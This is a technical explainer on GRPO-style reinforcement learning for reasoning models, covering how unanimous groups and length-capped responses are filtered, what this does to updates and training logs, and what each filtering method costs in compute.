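# Filtering unanimous groups and over-length responses in GRPO-style reinforcement learning for reasoning models

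## How a group of sampled answers becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a question, a checker scores the answer, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before giving a final answer. Mathematics and programming suit the method because an ordinary program can check the answers by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests.

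Much of the reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used to train the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses the differences between their scores to update the model. If the answers are all right or all wrong, there are no differences to use. Sometimes an answer also hits a length limit before it reaches a conclusion. Many recipes published since 2025 filter out both the unanimous groups and the cut-off answers, which changes what the model learns and what developers see in the training logs.

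### One training step

A GRPO step begins with a batch of prompts, each a question with a known answer. The model writes several responses to each prompt. A response (also called a rollout, output or completion) is one complete answer with its reasoning. The responses to one prompt at one step form a group of size G. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. For R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 per step. The model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ and some may be correct while others are wrong.

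The checker gives each response a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the G responses are correct, the group accuracy is k/G. This estimates the pass rate p, the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly. The estimate is rough when G is only 8 or 16.

GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, by subtracting the mean reward of the group and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

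$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group mean. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, instead compares rewards with the predictions of a second neural network, which is typically about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek devised GRPO to avoid the memory and computation this second network requires.

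Dividing by the spread of rewards within each group puts groups on a common scale, but some recipes omit this step. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a method for training models to reason about video, subtracts the mean without dividing. The *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's training library, describes an option to turn off the division, which may bias training according to how difficult a question is.

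In the final step, GRPO assigns each response's advantage to every token in it. For each token, the training program divides the token's probability under the new parameters by its probability under the parameters that generated the response. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the parameters to maximize the average of these products. This makes tokens in above-average responses more probable and tokens in below-average responses less probable. A clipping rule limits the change. Once the ratio has moved a set margin, commonly 0.2, away from 1 in the favoured direction, the token's contribution to the average stops increasing. The original version also includes a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself, though some later recipes omit it.

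Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a forty-line response goes wrong only in its last line, the update makes the correct lines less likely too.

### Two groups of eight

Take a prompt with eight responses, two of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, here √0.1875, or 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two large pushes upwards balance the six small pushes downwards. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation arrives at +1.62 and −0.54.)

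Other splits of eight work out as follows.

| Correct responses (k) | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage. It does not follow that lopsided groups move the model most. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the total push from one group with right-or-wrong rewards:

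$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here s̄₊ is the average direction that moves the parameters to make the correct responses more probable, s̄₋ is the same average for the wrong responses, and σ is the group's standard deviation. For a given difference between s̄₊ and s̄₋, the update is largest when half the responses are correct. This result ignores clipping and the KL penalty and holds exactly for the first update after sampling.

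Now suppose that all eight responses are correct. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so all eight advantages are zero. The training program multiplies every token's term by zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The same happens in the other kind of unanimous group, where all eight responses are wrong.

As written, the formula gives zero divided by zero in this case, which software has to handle. *EmoGavel* (2026), a recipe for training models to judge emotion, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages of an all-wrong group exactly zero. NVIDIA's training library includes a normalising function that skips samples with zero standard deviation, according to the manual page *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes that, depending on the implementation, the advantages may become numerically ill-conditioned instead of vanishing.

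Eight correct answers yield no update only because GRPO measures each response against its own group. Bay and Yearick point out that a method that compared responses with a fixed constant would still get a signal from them. The lack of an update also depends on rewarding correctness alone. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned by reinforcement alone, it added a format reward for placing reasoning inside the required tags. If eight answers were all wrong but only three ignored the tags, their rewards would differ and their advantages would not be zero. A unanimous group can also still change the model through other parts of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that such groups drop out of the reward part of the loss but may still contribute to other parts, such as a KL penalty.

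Whether a group comes out unanimous is partly luck. The probability is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With G = 8, a prompt that the model solves half the time produces a unanimous group less than 1% of the time. This rises to 43% at a pass rate of 0.9 and 66% at a pass rate of 0.05. The same prompt can produce a unanimous group at one step and a mixed group at the next. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates recorded for one 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at G = 8, even though the model would still have to generate all the responses.

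### The length limit

Every training run caps the number of tokens in a response. *DeepSeekMath* allowed 1,024. R1-Zero's cap was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, and its performance and response length both jumped when the cap changed. A response that reaches the cap is cut off, even in the middle of a sentence or an equation.

A cut-off response usually has nothing for the checking program to check, because the final answer comes at the end, often inside a box where the program looks for it. By default, the response counts as wrong. As He and colleagues note, it then receives a reward of 0 and a negative advantage, even if it would have ended correctly with more room. At the start of the first training stage for one of their 7-billion-parameter models, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of responses were cut off.

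In the group with two correct responses, a cut-off response gets an advantage of −0.58 on each of its tokens, the same as a response that reached a wrong answer. If seven responses are correct and the eighth is cut off on its way to the same answer, the eighth gets −2.65, the most negative advantage possible in a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, even though it differs from the other seven only in length. With a higher length limit, all eight would have been correct and the group would have contributed nothing to the update.

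### The filters

Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, while drop-only filtering discards these groups without replacing them. Overlong filtering excludes cut-off responses from the loss, so they are neither rewarded nor penalized. Soft overlong punishment applies a penalty that grows with length over an interval just below the limit. The raw responses are everything the model sampled, and the kept batch is what remains after filtering.

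*DAPO*, published by ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and partners in March 2025, made this kind of filtering widely known. It combined dynamic sampling with both treatments of over-length responses and came with open code. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, explicitly adopts *DAPO*'s replacement of unanimous groups. The manual of another training library, Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, cites *DAPO* as recommending that cut-off responses be left out of the loss, though the library leaves that option off by default. *Tempo-Zero* (October 2026) omits groups with equal rewards from the update but penalizes responses that hit the length cap.

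### Truncated and censored records

Filters also affect the record that a run leaves behind, which can end up either censored or truncated, in statisticians' terms. Suppose an airline weighs 1,000 suitcases on a scale that reads no higher than 30 kg, and 50 of them are heavier. If the clerk writes "30 kg" for each of those 50, the record is censored. It still has 1,000 entries, and anyone can count how many reached the limit. If the clerk turns the 50 away and writes nothing, the record is truncated. It has 950 entries, and nothing in it shows that any suitcases are missing. Both records understate the average weight of all 1,000 suitcases, the truncated one by more.

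Henrich and Klauer (2026), in *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan*, define truncation and censoring for psychology experiments in which people must respond before a deadline, a case very close to a length limit. Let f be the density of the true values, U the limit, and F(U) the share of true values at or below it. The truncated record has density f(x)/F(U) up to the limit and zero beyond it, where dividing by F(U) makes the remaining density total 1. The censored record keeps f(x) below the limit and places the remaining share, 1 − F(U), at the limit itself. Henrich and Klauer warn that either process can strongly distort means, standard deviations and correlations.

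A log of raw response lengths is censored at the length limit. *DAPO* sets this limit at 20,480 tokens, so every cut-off response is recorded as 20,480 tokens long, however long it would have run. If the software removes those responses before it computes the statistics, the log is truncated instead. Dynamic sampling truncates the group accuracies in a batch at both ends because it removes every group with an accuracy of 0 or 1.

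"Truncated" has different meanings in machine learning and statistics, which can cause confusion. Machine-learning papers call a single response truncated if it hit the length limit. Both *DAPO* and He et al. use the word this way, as does Unsloth's option for ignoring such responses, `mask_truncated_completions`. A statistician would call a log that includes these responses censored, and would call it truncated only after someone removed them.

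Filtering affects how training logs should be read, which is easy to miss because the logs look normal. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels that used groups of eight, easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run and the hard prompts under study to 2.14. Once the model solved a prompt every time, or failed it every time, that prompt stopped appearing in the logs. A prompt's last recorded reward was therefore a poor guide to the model's final performance on it, so the study sorted prompts by the slope of their rewards over training instead.

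## Choosing how to discard all-correct and all-wrong groups

A developer who filters out unanimous groups must decide whether and how to replace them in the batch. *DAPO* replaces them with groups from other prompts. Later recipes leave their places empty, limit the search for replacements, or choose prompts so that fewer groups are unanimous.

### Dynamic sampling, step by step

*DAPO* assembles each training batch as follows.

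1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Generate G responses to each prompt with the current model.
3. Check the responses and count the correct ones, k, in each group.
4. Discard every group with k = 0 or k = G, and put the others in a buffer.
5. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, return to step 1 and draw more prompts. The model's parameters do not change in the meantime.
6. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

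In *DAPO*'s main run, N was 512 and G was 16, so each batch contained 8,192 responses, all from mixed groups. The training program split them into 16 portions of 512 and took one gradient step on each. This procedure keeps the batch size constant, but the amount of generation varies from batch to batch.

*DAPO* introduced the refill because the share of prompts with every answer correct kept rising during training. Without replacements, fewer groups would have contributed to each update and the gradient would have become noisier.

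When the *DAPO* team added dynamic sampling, the last technique in its recipe, the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 42% to 50%. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running *DAPO* in the open training library verl, reports a much smaller gain in its reproduction runs, from 50% without dynamic sampling to 52% with it. That difference is less than one problem out of 30, and the guide lists a single run for each setting. Dynamic sampling may well improve accuracy, but these results do not establish by how much.

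### Dropping groups without replacing them

Drop-only filtering ends the search at step 4 and trains on the groups that remain. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, chose this variant for ScaleRL, a recipe they assembled from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They sampled 48 prompts per batch, with 16 responses each, and found that accuracy levelled off higher when they averaged the loss over only the mixed groups than when they averaged it over all the sampled prompts.

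Their loss had no KL penalty, so unanimous groups added nothing to the total in either version. The two versions divided that total by different numbers. If 24 of the 48 groups are unanimous, dividing by 48 gives an update half as large as dividing by 24. The shrinkage also changes during training as the share of unanimous groups rises or falls. Optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size, cancel much of a constant shrinkage but adjust late when the shrinkage changes.

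The gain was modest in the context of the whole recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one design choice at a time in the finished recipe, most runs reached a similar accuracy and differed mainly in how much computation they needed.

Anyone implementing drop-only filtering has to find every place where batch size enters the calculation. *DAPO*'s loss divides by the total number of tokens, so a unanimous group left in that count dilutes the update in proportion to the length of its responses. ScaleRL divides advantages by their standard deviation across the whole batch, not within each group, so zeros from unanimous groups would reduce that standard deviation and enlarge the remaining advantages. If half the responses have zero advantage, the others become √2, or about 1.41, times as large. If the program also averages over all the sampled groups, the two effects partly cancel, and the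 update is 0.71 times as large as it would be with filtering.

If a recipe includes a KL penalty, a group with zero advantages still contributes to it, so the designer must also decide whether to keep that contribution. *Pangu Embedded* (2025), a report on a Huawei reasoning model, describes a mask that removes every response with zero advantage from both the reward and KL parts of the loss. With right-or-wrong rewards, this is the same as dropping unanimous groups, but with graded rewards it also removes any response in a mixed group that happens to score exactly the group's mean.

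*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training without such a mask on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the update, so training mostly held the model near its reference copy.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) tested GRPO with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. On hard problems, excluding unanimous groups from both terms reduced instability but did not eliminate it. Training was most stable without either term, so the study left both out on those problems.

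### Limiting the search for replacements

A refill loop has no built-in limit, so if a model fails nearly every prompt in the training set, the program can generate for hours without filling a batch. *ReToolSQL* avoids the loop by drawing all its candidates at once. For each place in the batch, it draws 12 candidate prompts and generates 16 responses to each, or 192 in total. It then keeps as many mixed groups as the batch has room for. Any places left empty contribute nothing to the update. Every step therefore generates the same number of responses, but the batch is smaller when there are too few mixed groups to fill it.

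verl keeps the loop but caps it. Its example configuration contains these settings for group filtering:

| Setting | Example value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_batch_size` | 1,536 | Prompts drawn in each round |
| `train_batch_size` | 512 | Mixed groups needed for an update |
| `filter_groups.enable` | True | Turns the filter on |
| `filter_groups.metric` | `acc` | The quantity that must differ within a group |
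| `filter_groups.max_num_gen_batches` | 10 | Maximum number of rounds; zero or less means no limit |

If ten rounds do not produce 512 mixed groups, the program stops with an error message that suggests checking the data. Ten rounds cover 15,360 prompts, so this happens only when fewer than 1 group in 30 is mixed. A developer has to change the code to continue training with a partly filled batch, as in *ReToolSQL*.

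If each round draws three times as many prompts as the batch needs, one round is enough when at least a third of the groups are mixed. Just below a third, the program needs a second round, which doubles the amount of generation. At 30%, for example, the first 1,536 prompts yield about 461 of the 512 mixed groups needed, so the program generates responses to another 1,536 and ends up with about 922. It trains on the first 512 and discards the other 410 usable groups. Smaller rounds would waste fewer groups but would leave processors idle more often while the last long responses finish.

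Other libraries offer fewer controls. The *DAPO* page in the ms-swift manual describes an on-off switch, `dynamic_sample`, and a cap, `max_resample_times`, which is set to 3 in its example. *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* (Zeng, 2025), a page in the AReaL documentation, lists a single switch, `actor.dynamic_sampling`. As of September 2025, that page described the algorithm as experimental and had no baseline results for it.

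Surplus groups can be partly reused. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, cache the surplus prompts and start the next batch with them. They generate new responses because the model has changed since the old ones. This keeps the information that a prompt recently produced a mixed group, but not the computation spent on the responses. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) returns both surplus and unanimous prompts to the pool. A prompt that the model always fails now may become solvable later, and one that it always solves may produce failures again as the model changes.

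Some recipes use the extra generation to retry the same prompt. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write machine-checked mathematical proofs, where correct answers can be very rare. When every proof in a group fails, it generates another group for the same theorem, repeating until a proof succeeds or it reaches a cap, for example 3. At a pass rate of 0.05, one group of eight has a 34% chance of containing a correct response, and three groups have a 71% chance. *DAPO*'s refill would usually replace such a prompt with an easier one. Redrawing keeps hard prompts in training, but it can use every allowed attempt on a theorem that the model cannot prove.

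*Allspark* (2026) screens prompts using responses that never enter the loss. It generates eight responses to a candidate prompt, accepts the prompt if between one and seven are correct, and then generates a fresh group for the update. The fresh group can still be unanimous, in which case the program drops it too, so this screening method uses a lot of compute.

### When generation and training run at the same time

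In *DAPO*'s procedure, the program waits for every response before it filters and updates. Many large systems are asynchronous, with some processors generating continuously while others train, so refilling the batch needs no separate rounds. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the term "active sampling" for its version, which keeps generating and filtering until the batch contains only responses with a non-zero gradient.

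*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, also describes filtering in an asynchronous system. The system removes groups with zero advantage when forming batches, and each batch contains a fixed number of responses. This implies that later groups replace the removed ones, though the report does not explicitly describe a refill step.

Continuous generation can favour short responses. A group is complete only when its longest response has finished, so groups of short responses reach the training program first. If the program took the first 512 mixed groups and cancelled the rest, the model would train on too many prompts that it answers briefly, and the average response length in the batch would fall without any change in how the model writes. Discarding unanimous groups strengthens this bias, because the program must check more groups to fill each batch.

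The bias is mostly temporary if unfinished groups stay in the queue. A slow group misses one batch but enters a later one, so the mix of lengths is about right over a long run. *Magistral* explicitly required the lengths of completed responses to follow the same distribution as the training data, even though the longest responses took up to five times as long as the shortest. Its generators receive new parameters mid-response and continue generating, so a weight update does not cancel slow responses.

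Limiting the age of groups can bring the bias back. *Allspark* discards queued groups generated by a model version more than two updates old. Slow groups are the most likely to exceed such a limit because the model is updated more times while they are being generated. Teams can check whether this is happening by logging the lengths of discarded groups, with unanimous and outdated groups recorded separately.

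### Narrower acceptance bands

Dynamic sampling accepts any mixed group, but Zhang and Stratos accept only mixed groups with at least half the responses wrong. They use groups of eight, so they keep those with one to four correct responses. They also permanently remove a prompt once more than 80% of its responses in one group are correct, which means at least seven of the eight. Prompts with five or six correct responses are left out of the current batch but can return.

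ReNCE replaces GRPO's loss with one that teaches the model to distinguish the best responses in a group from the rest. Starting from a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for *DAPO* and 60.3% for GRPO. Because the loss differs as well as the filter, these figures do not isolate the effect of the band. In a separate comparison, Zhang and Stratos report that their method did significantly better with the band than with a filter that removed only unanimous groups. That result might not carry over to GRPO, whose loss treats easy and hard mixed groups differently.

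An implementation of the ReNCE rule should check that at least one response in the group is correct before permanently retiring a prompt as mastered. The published algorithm counts every response that ties for the highest reward in the group as "positive". If all eight responses are wrong and receive the same reward, the positive share is 100%, and the prompt meets the condition for retirement. This contradicts the stated aim of letting hard prompts return when the model improves.

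Permanently removing a prompt based on one small group is also prone to error. A prompt that the model solves 60% of the time has an 11% chance of yielding seven or eight correct responses out of eight each time it is sampled. Khatri and colleagues use a stricter threshold, tracking each prompt's accuracy over time and removing the prompt from later passes through the data once its accuracy reaches 90%. In their experiments, this raised the accuracy at which training levelled off. They based the rule on the observation that once a prompt becomes easy, it usually stays easy.

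### Predicting unanimity before generation

The filters described so far identify a unanimous group only after the model has generated its responses. Other methods try to predict which prompts are likely to produce unanimous groups and skip them. The simplest of these methods rely on each prompt's recent history. GRESO, introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2025, skips prompts whose recent groups were uninformative, but does so at random so that those prompts are still sampled occasionally.

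*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) compared GRESO, dynamic sampling and ARCUS. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO averaged 34.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, GRESO 35.8%, dynamic sampling 36.5% and ARCUS 37.6%. GRESO needed about a third fewer responses than dynamic sampling, and ARCUS needed fewer than either. These numbers come from the developers of ARCUS, which competes with GRESO and dynamic sampling.

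ARCUS stores an estimated pass rate for each prompt, together with the uncertainty of the estimate. It converts pass rates to a different scale:

$$\psi = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

The conversion makes the sampling error nearly independent of the pass rate, p, for mixed groups. The variance of k/n is p(1 − p)/n, but on the new scale it is about 1/(4n), so a standard tracking algorithm (a Kalman filter) can update the estimates for all mixed groups in the same way. For unanimous groups, a separate rule moves the estimate towards 0 or 1. Between visits to a prompt, the program shifts its estimate upwards to allow for the model's progress. It then favours prompts near a target difficulty that are likely to give mixed groups, draws 25% more of them than the batch needs, and discards any that still come out unanimous.

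A prompt the model has not yet seen has no history. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small language model to predict the pass rate from the text of the question. The method, DEPO, uses every prompt for the first 100 steps while the estimator learns from the results. After that, it generates responses only for prompts with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimator keeps learning from those groups.

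With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DEPO averaged 39.4% on five benchmarks, close to *DAPO*'s 39.8%, and used 530 GPU-hours compared with *DAPO*'s 905. Replacing dynamic sampling in *DAPO* with the estimator gave the best result, 40.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, gains over GRPO were smaller, from 0.3 to 1.5 points depending on the training data.

DEPO does not guarantee mixed groups. Even with a perfect prediction, a prompt at the 0.2 boundary gives a unanimous group of eight 17% of the time. The estimator also gets no new results for prompts it rejects, so a mistaken rejection can persist. Letting through a small random share of rejected prompts would help catch such mistakes.

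Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, try to predict further ahead. Two prompts with the same pass rate today are equally likely to give unanimous groups now, but one may soon become solvable while the other stays out of reach. Their method, Aperture, begins with a short trial run of GRPO on 512 prompts. It then samples four responses to every prompt in the training set from both the original model and the briefly trained one. From the two estimated pass rates, p₀ before and p₁ after, it computes a score:

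$$s = \left[1 - p_1^G - (1-p_1)^G\right]\cdot\left[(1-p_0)^G - (1-p_1)^G\right]$$

The score is zero if the pass rate fell. The first bracket is the chance of a mixed group after the trial run, and the second is the drop in the chance of an all-wrong group. With G = 8, a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.412, because the model has just begun to solve it. One that rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores only 0.001, despite the larger gain in accuracy, because the model could already solve it and most later groups for that prompt will be all correct.

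The main run samples high-scoring prompts more often but leaves every prompt some chance of selection. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mixed groups in mathematics training from 45.8% to 60.7%, and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The preparation required generation equal to 14.7% of the main run's. Ellison and colleagues also report 38.5% for dynamic sampling and 40.1% for the two methods together. However, their dynamic sampling redraws the same prompt after a unanimous group, while *DAPO* moves on to other prompts, so the results are not a comparison with *DAPO*'s procedure. The prompt scores depend on the model, the reward and the group size, and need rechecking if any of these changes.

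*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, reduces the share of unanimous groups without predicting them. Widening the model's exploration lowered the rate of unanimous groups by 17%, and sampling more responses per prompt lowered it further. With all the report's measures in place, about 5% of groups were still unanimous.

### Learning from unanimous groups

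When a model's eight answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, they are evidence of whether it can solve the problem. To learn from them, a method needs a comparison or signal from outside the group.

A fixed reference is the most direct way to do this. If the program subtracts 0.5 from every reward instead of the group's mean, each response in an all-correct group gets an advantage of +0.5 and each one in an all-wrong group gets −0.5. How much this adds follows from a standard result about policy gradients. Let ∇p be the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, and leave out clipping and the division by the standard deviation. The average update over many groups is then

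$$\text{fixed reference: } \nabla p \qquad\qquad \text{group mean: } \left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)\nabla p$$

Subtracting the group mean and subtracting a fixed reference give updates that point the same way on average, whatever constant serves as the reference. With groups of eight, the average group-mean update is seven-eighths as large as the fixed-reference one, and all of it comes from mixed groups. A fixed reference spreads the update over more groups. For a prompt the model always solves, this adds only noise, because making one correct answer more probable takes probability from others that are equally correct. For an all-wrong group, the update makes eight wrong answers less probable without an example of a right one, so the freed probability may go to other wrong answers.

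RL-ZVP, a method by Le and colleagues, uses the model's own uncertainty to train on all-correct and all-wrong groups. Ellison and colleagues call this general approach entropy-guided shaping. The update makes all-correct responses more probable and all-wrong responses less probable, and the model's entropy, or uncertainty, at each token sets how strongly the update acts on that token. Entropy does not show which step caused the success or failure, so the method depends on uncertain tokens being the ones worth changing.

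Additional rewards, such as R1-Zero's format reward, can also supply a signal. *ReToolSQL* includes rewards for identifying the relevant parts of a database, partly for this purpose. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give such secondary rewards far too much weight. In the ReNCE reward scheme, a wrong answer earns 0.1 if the model puts it in the required box and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, a group with seven boxed wrong answers and one unboxed wrong answer would produce advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, the same as a group with seven correct answers and one wrong answer.

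When a group's answers are all wrong but their total rewards differ, the filter's metric determines whether the group is kept. verl discards the group if the metric is `acc` and keeps it if the metric is based on total reward. The same choice of metric arises with length penalties.

A unanimous group can be useful even if it never enters the loss. ARCUS and DEPO both use the group's result to improve their predictions, and GDEPO retries a theorem after an all-wrong group. These uses avoid the noisy updates that a fixed reference can cause.

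### Which choice suits which run

No published experiment compares all these methods on the same model with the same compute budget, so the recommendations below are based on how the methods work and on the results of the separate experiments above.

| Condition | Suitable choice | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Each update needs the same number of useful groups, and spare generation is available | Dynamic sampling | Cap the number of rounds and record how often the run reaches the cap |
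| Generation is the main expense, and batches are large enough to lose some groups | Drop-only filtering | Average the loss over the kept groups |
| Every step must generate the same number of responses | One oversampled draw, with unfilled places left empty | Record how many places stay empty |
| Generation and training run at the same time | Continuous refill from a queue | Carry slow groups over to later batches |
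| Training passes over the same prompts many times | Retiring mastered prompts | Require more evidence than one small group |
| Much of the training set is far too easy or too hard | Prediction before generation | Keep sampling a few rejected prompts |
| Hard prompts are scarce and valuable | Redrawing the same prompt | Set a limit for prompts the model never solves |

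## What discarding unanimous groups changes and what it costs

How much these methods can help, and how large their drawbacks are, depends on the share of groups that are unanimous. That share varies with the model, the training set and the group size, and it changes as the model improves.

### How often groups are unanimous

A group is unanimous when its G independently sampled responses are all correct or all wrong, which happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

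The expected share of unanimous groups in a training set is the average of this formula over the prompts. It depends on how pass rates vary across prompts, as well as on their average. If a model solves every prompt half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are unanimous. If it solves half the prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, its average pass rate is still 50%, but 66% of the groups are unanimous.

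Bay and Yearick calculated this average for Big-Math at several group sizes. The recorded solve rates come from Llama-3.1-8B, which attempted each problem 64 times. The right-hand columns below show how much generation is needed for one mixed group, based on Bay and Yearick's percentages.

| Group size (G) | Unanimous groups | Groups sampled per mixed group | Responses sampled per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
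| 4 | 59% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 8 | 44% | 1.8 | 14 |
| 16 | 32% | 1.5 | 24 |
| 32 | 23% | 1.3 | 42 |
| 64 | 17% | 1.2 | 77 |

Larger groups are unanimous less often, and their updates are closer to the one that an unlimited number of responses would give, but each mixed group takes more responses to produce. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, a group of eight gives on average 54% of that update, counting unanimous groups as zero. Reaching 95% takes a group of 69, or a group of 11 if the pass rate is 0.5.

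Bay and Yearick also drew groups directly from the 64 recorded attempts. Of these groups, 59% were unanimous at G = 4, 43% at G = 8 and 30% at G = 16, close to the values calculated with the formula.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none. Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as unanimous at any group size. The true share is probably lower, because a problem the model failed 64 times may be very hard rather than impossible. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

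### Same direction, longer step

A unanimous group adds nothing to the reward part of the update, so removing it cannot change the direction of that part. The identity from the first section, which Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity, follows from the advantages in a mixed group. With k correct responses out of G, each correct response has an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)). The average over the group is

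$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar{s}_+ - (G-k)\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar{s}_-\right] = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

As before, s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions that make the correct and wrong responses, respectively, more probable. The positive advantages in a group sum to √(k(G − k)), and the negative ones sum to −√(k(G − k)).

Now let m be the share of sampled groups that are mixed. The average update over all sampled groups is

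$$\mathbb{E}[g] = m\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] + (1-m)\cdot 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{m}$$

If the program fills the batch with mixed groups from the same pool of prompts, the expected update points in the same direction as without the filter but is 1/m times as long, where m is the fraction of groups that are mixed. At the Big-Math rate for groups of eight, m is 0.56, so the update is 1.79 times as long.

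At this rate, dynamic sampling has to sample about 914 groups to get 512 mixed ones. The other 402 would have contributed zero, so discarding them doesn't change the sum of the updates. Dynamic sampling divides this sum by 512, while an unfiltered batch of 914 groups divides it by 914. Apart from the step size, dynamic sampling is therefore the same as training on a larger unfiltered batch whose size adjusts to the share of mixed groups.

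Refilling the batch with mixed groups also makes each step less noisy, because the step draws on 512 mixed groups instead of the roughly 287 in an unfiltered batch of the same size. When random variation between groups is much larger than the average update, the noise relative to the length of the update is multiplied by √m, where m is the mixed share of the unfiltered batch. Here √m is about 0.75. Drop-only filtering lengthens the step in the same way if the program averages over the kept groups, but it does not reduce the relative noise, because the number of mixed groups stays at 287.

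AdamW, the optimiser that *DAPO* uses, cancels most of this lengthening. When noise makes up most of the gradient, a refilled batch moves the model about 1/√m times as far in the useful direction per step. With m = 0.56, each step makes 1.34 times the progress but requires generating 1.79 times as many responses. By this rough estimate, using the extra responses for additional unfiltered steps would achieve more, unless the larger batch adds little time to each step or the developer raises the learning rate to take advantage of the lower noise.

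Redrawing the same prompt instead of moving on to another changes the balance between prompts, and with it the direction of the combined update. Suppose half the prompts in a pool have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half a pass rate of 0.05. With groups of eight, 99% of the groups for the easier prompts are mixed, compared with 34% for the harder ones and 66% overall. Moving on to other prompts from the pool multiplies the expected contribution of both kinds of prompt by 1.51. Redrawing each prompt until its group is mixed multiplies the expected contribution of the easier prompts by 1.01 and that of the harder ones by 2.97.

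The filter does not shift training towards the easier prompts, although they make up only half the pool and supply about 75% of the groups in the refilled batch. Without the filter, the same share of the mixed groups would come from those prompts, and the unanimous groups would have no effect.

Discarding all-correct groups also does not make a model forget the problems it has mastered, at least when the loss contains only the reward term, because those groups produce no gradient in plain GRPO either. If the model starts to fail on such a problem again, some of its groups will contain both correct and incorrect responses and return to training, unless the program has permanently removed the prompt.

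### When the scaling argument fails

The factor is exactly 1/m when each group's advantages depend only on that group and every group counts equally. *DAPO* averages its loss over tokens, so its factor depends on the share of tokens, not groups, that the filter keeps. The direction is still unchanged for any one batch, but the factor varies from batch to batch.

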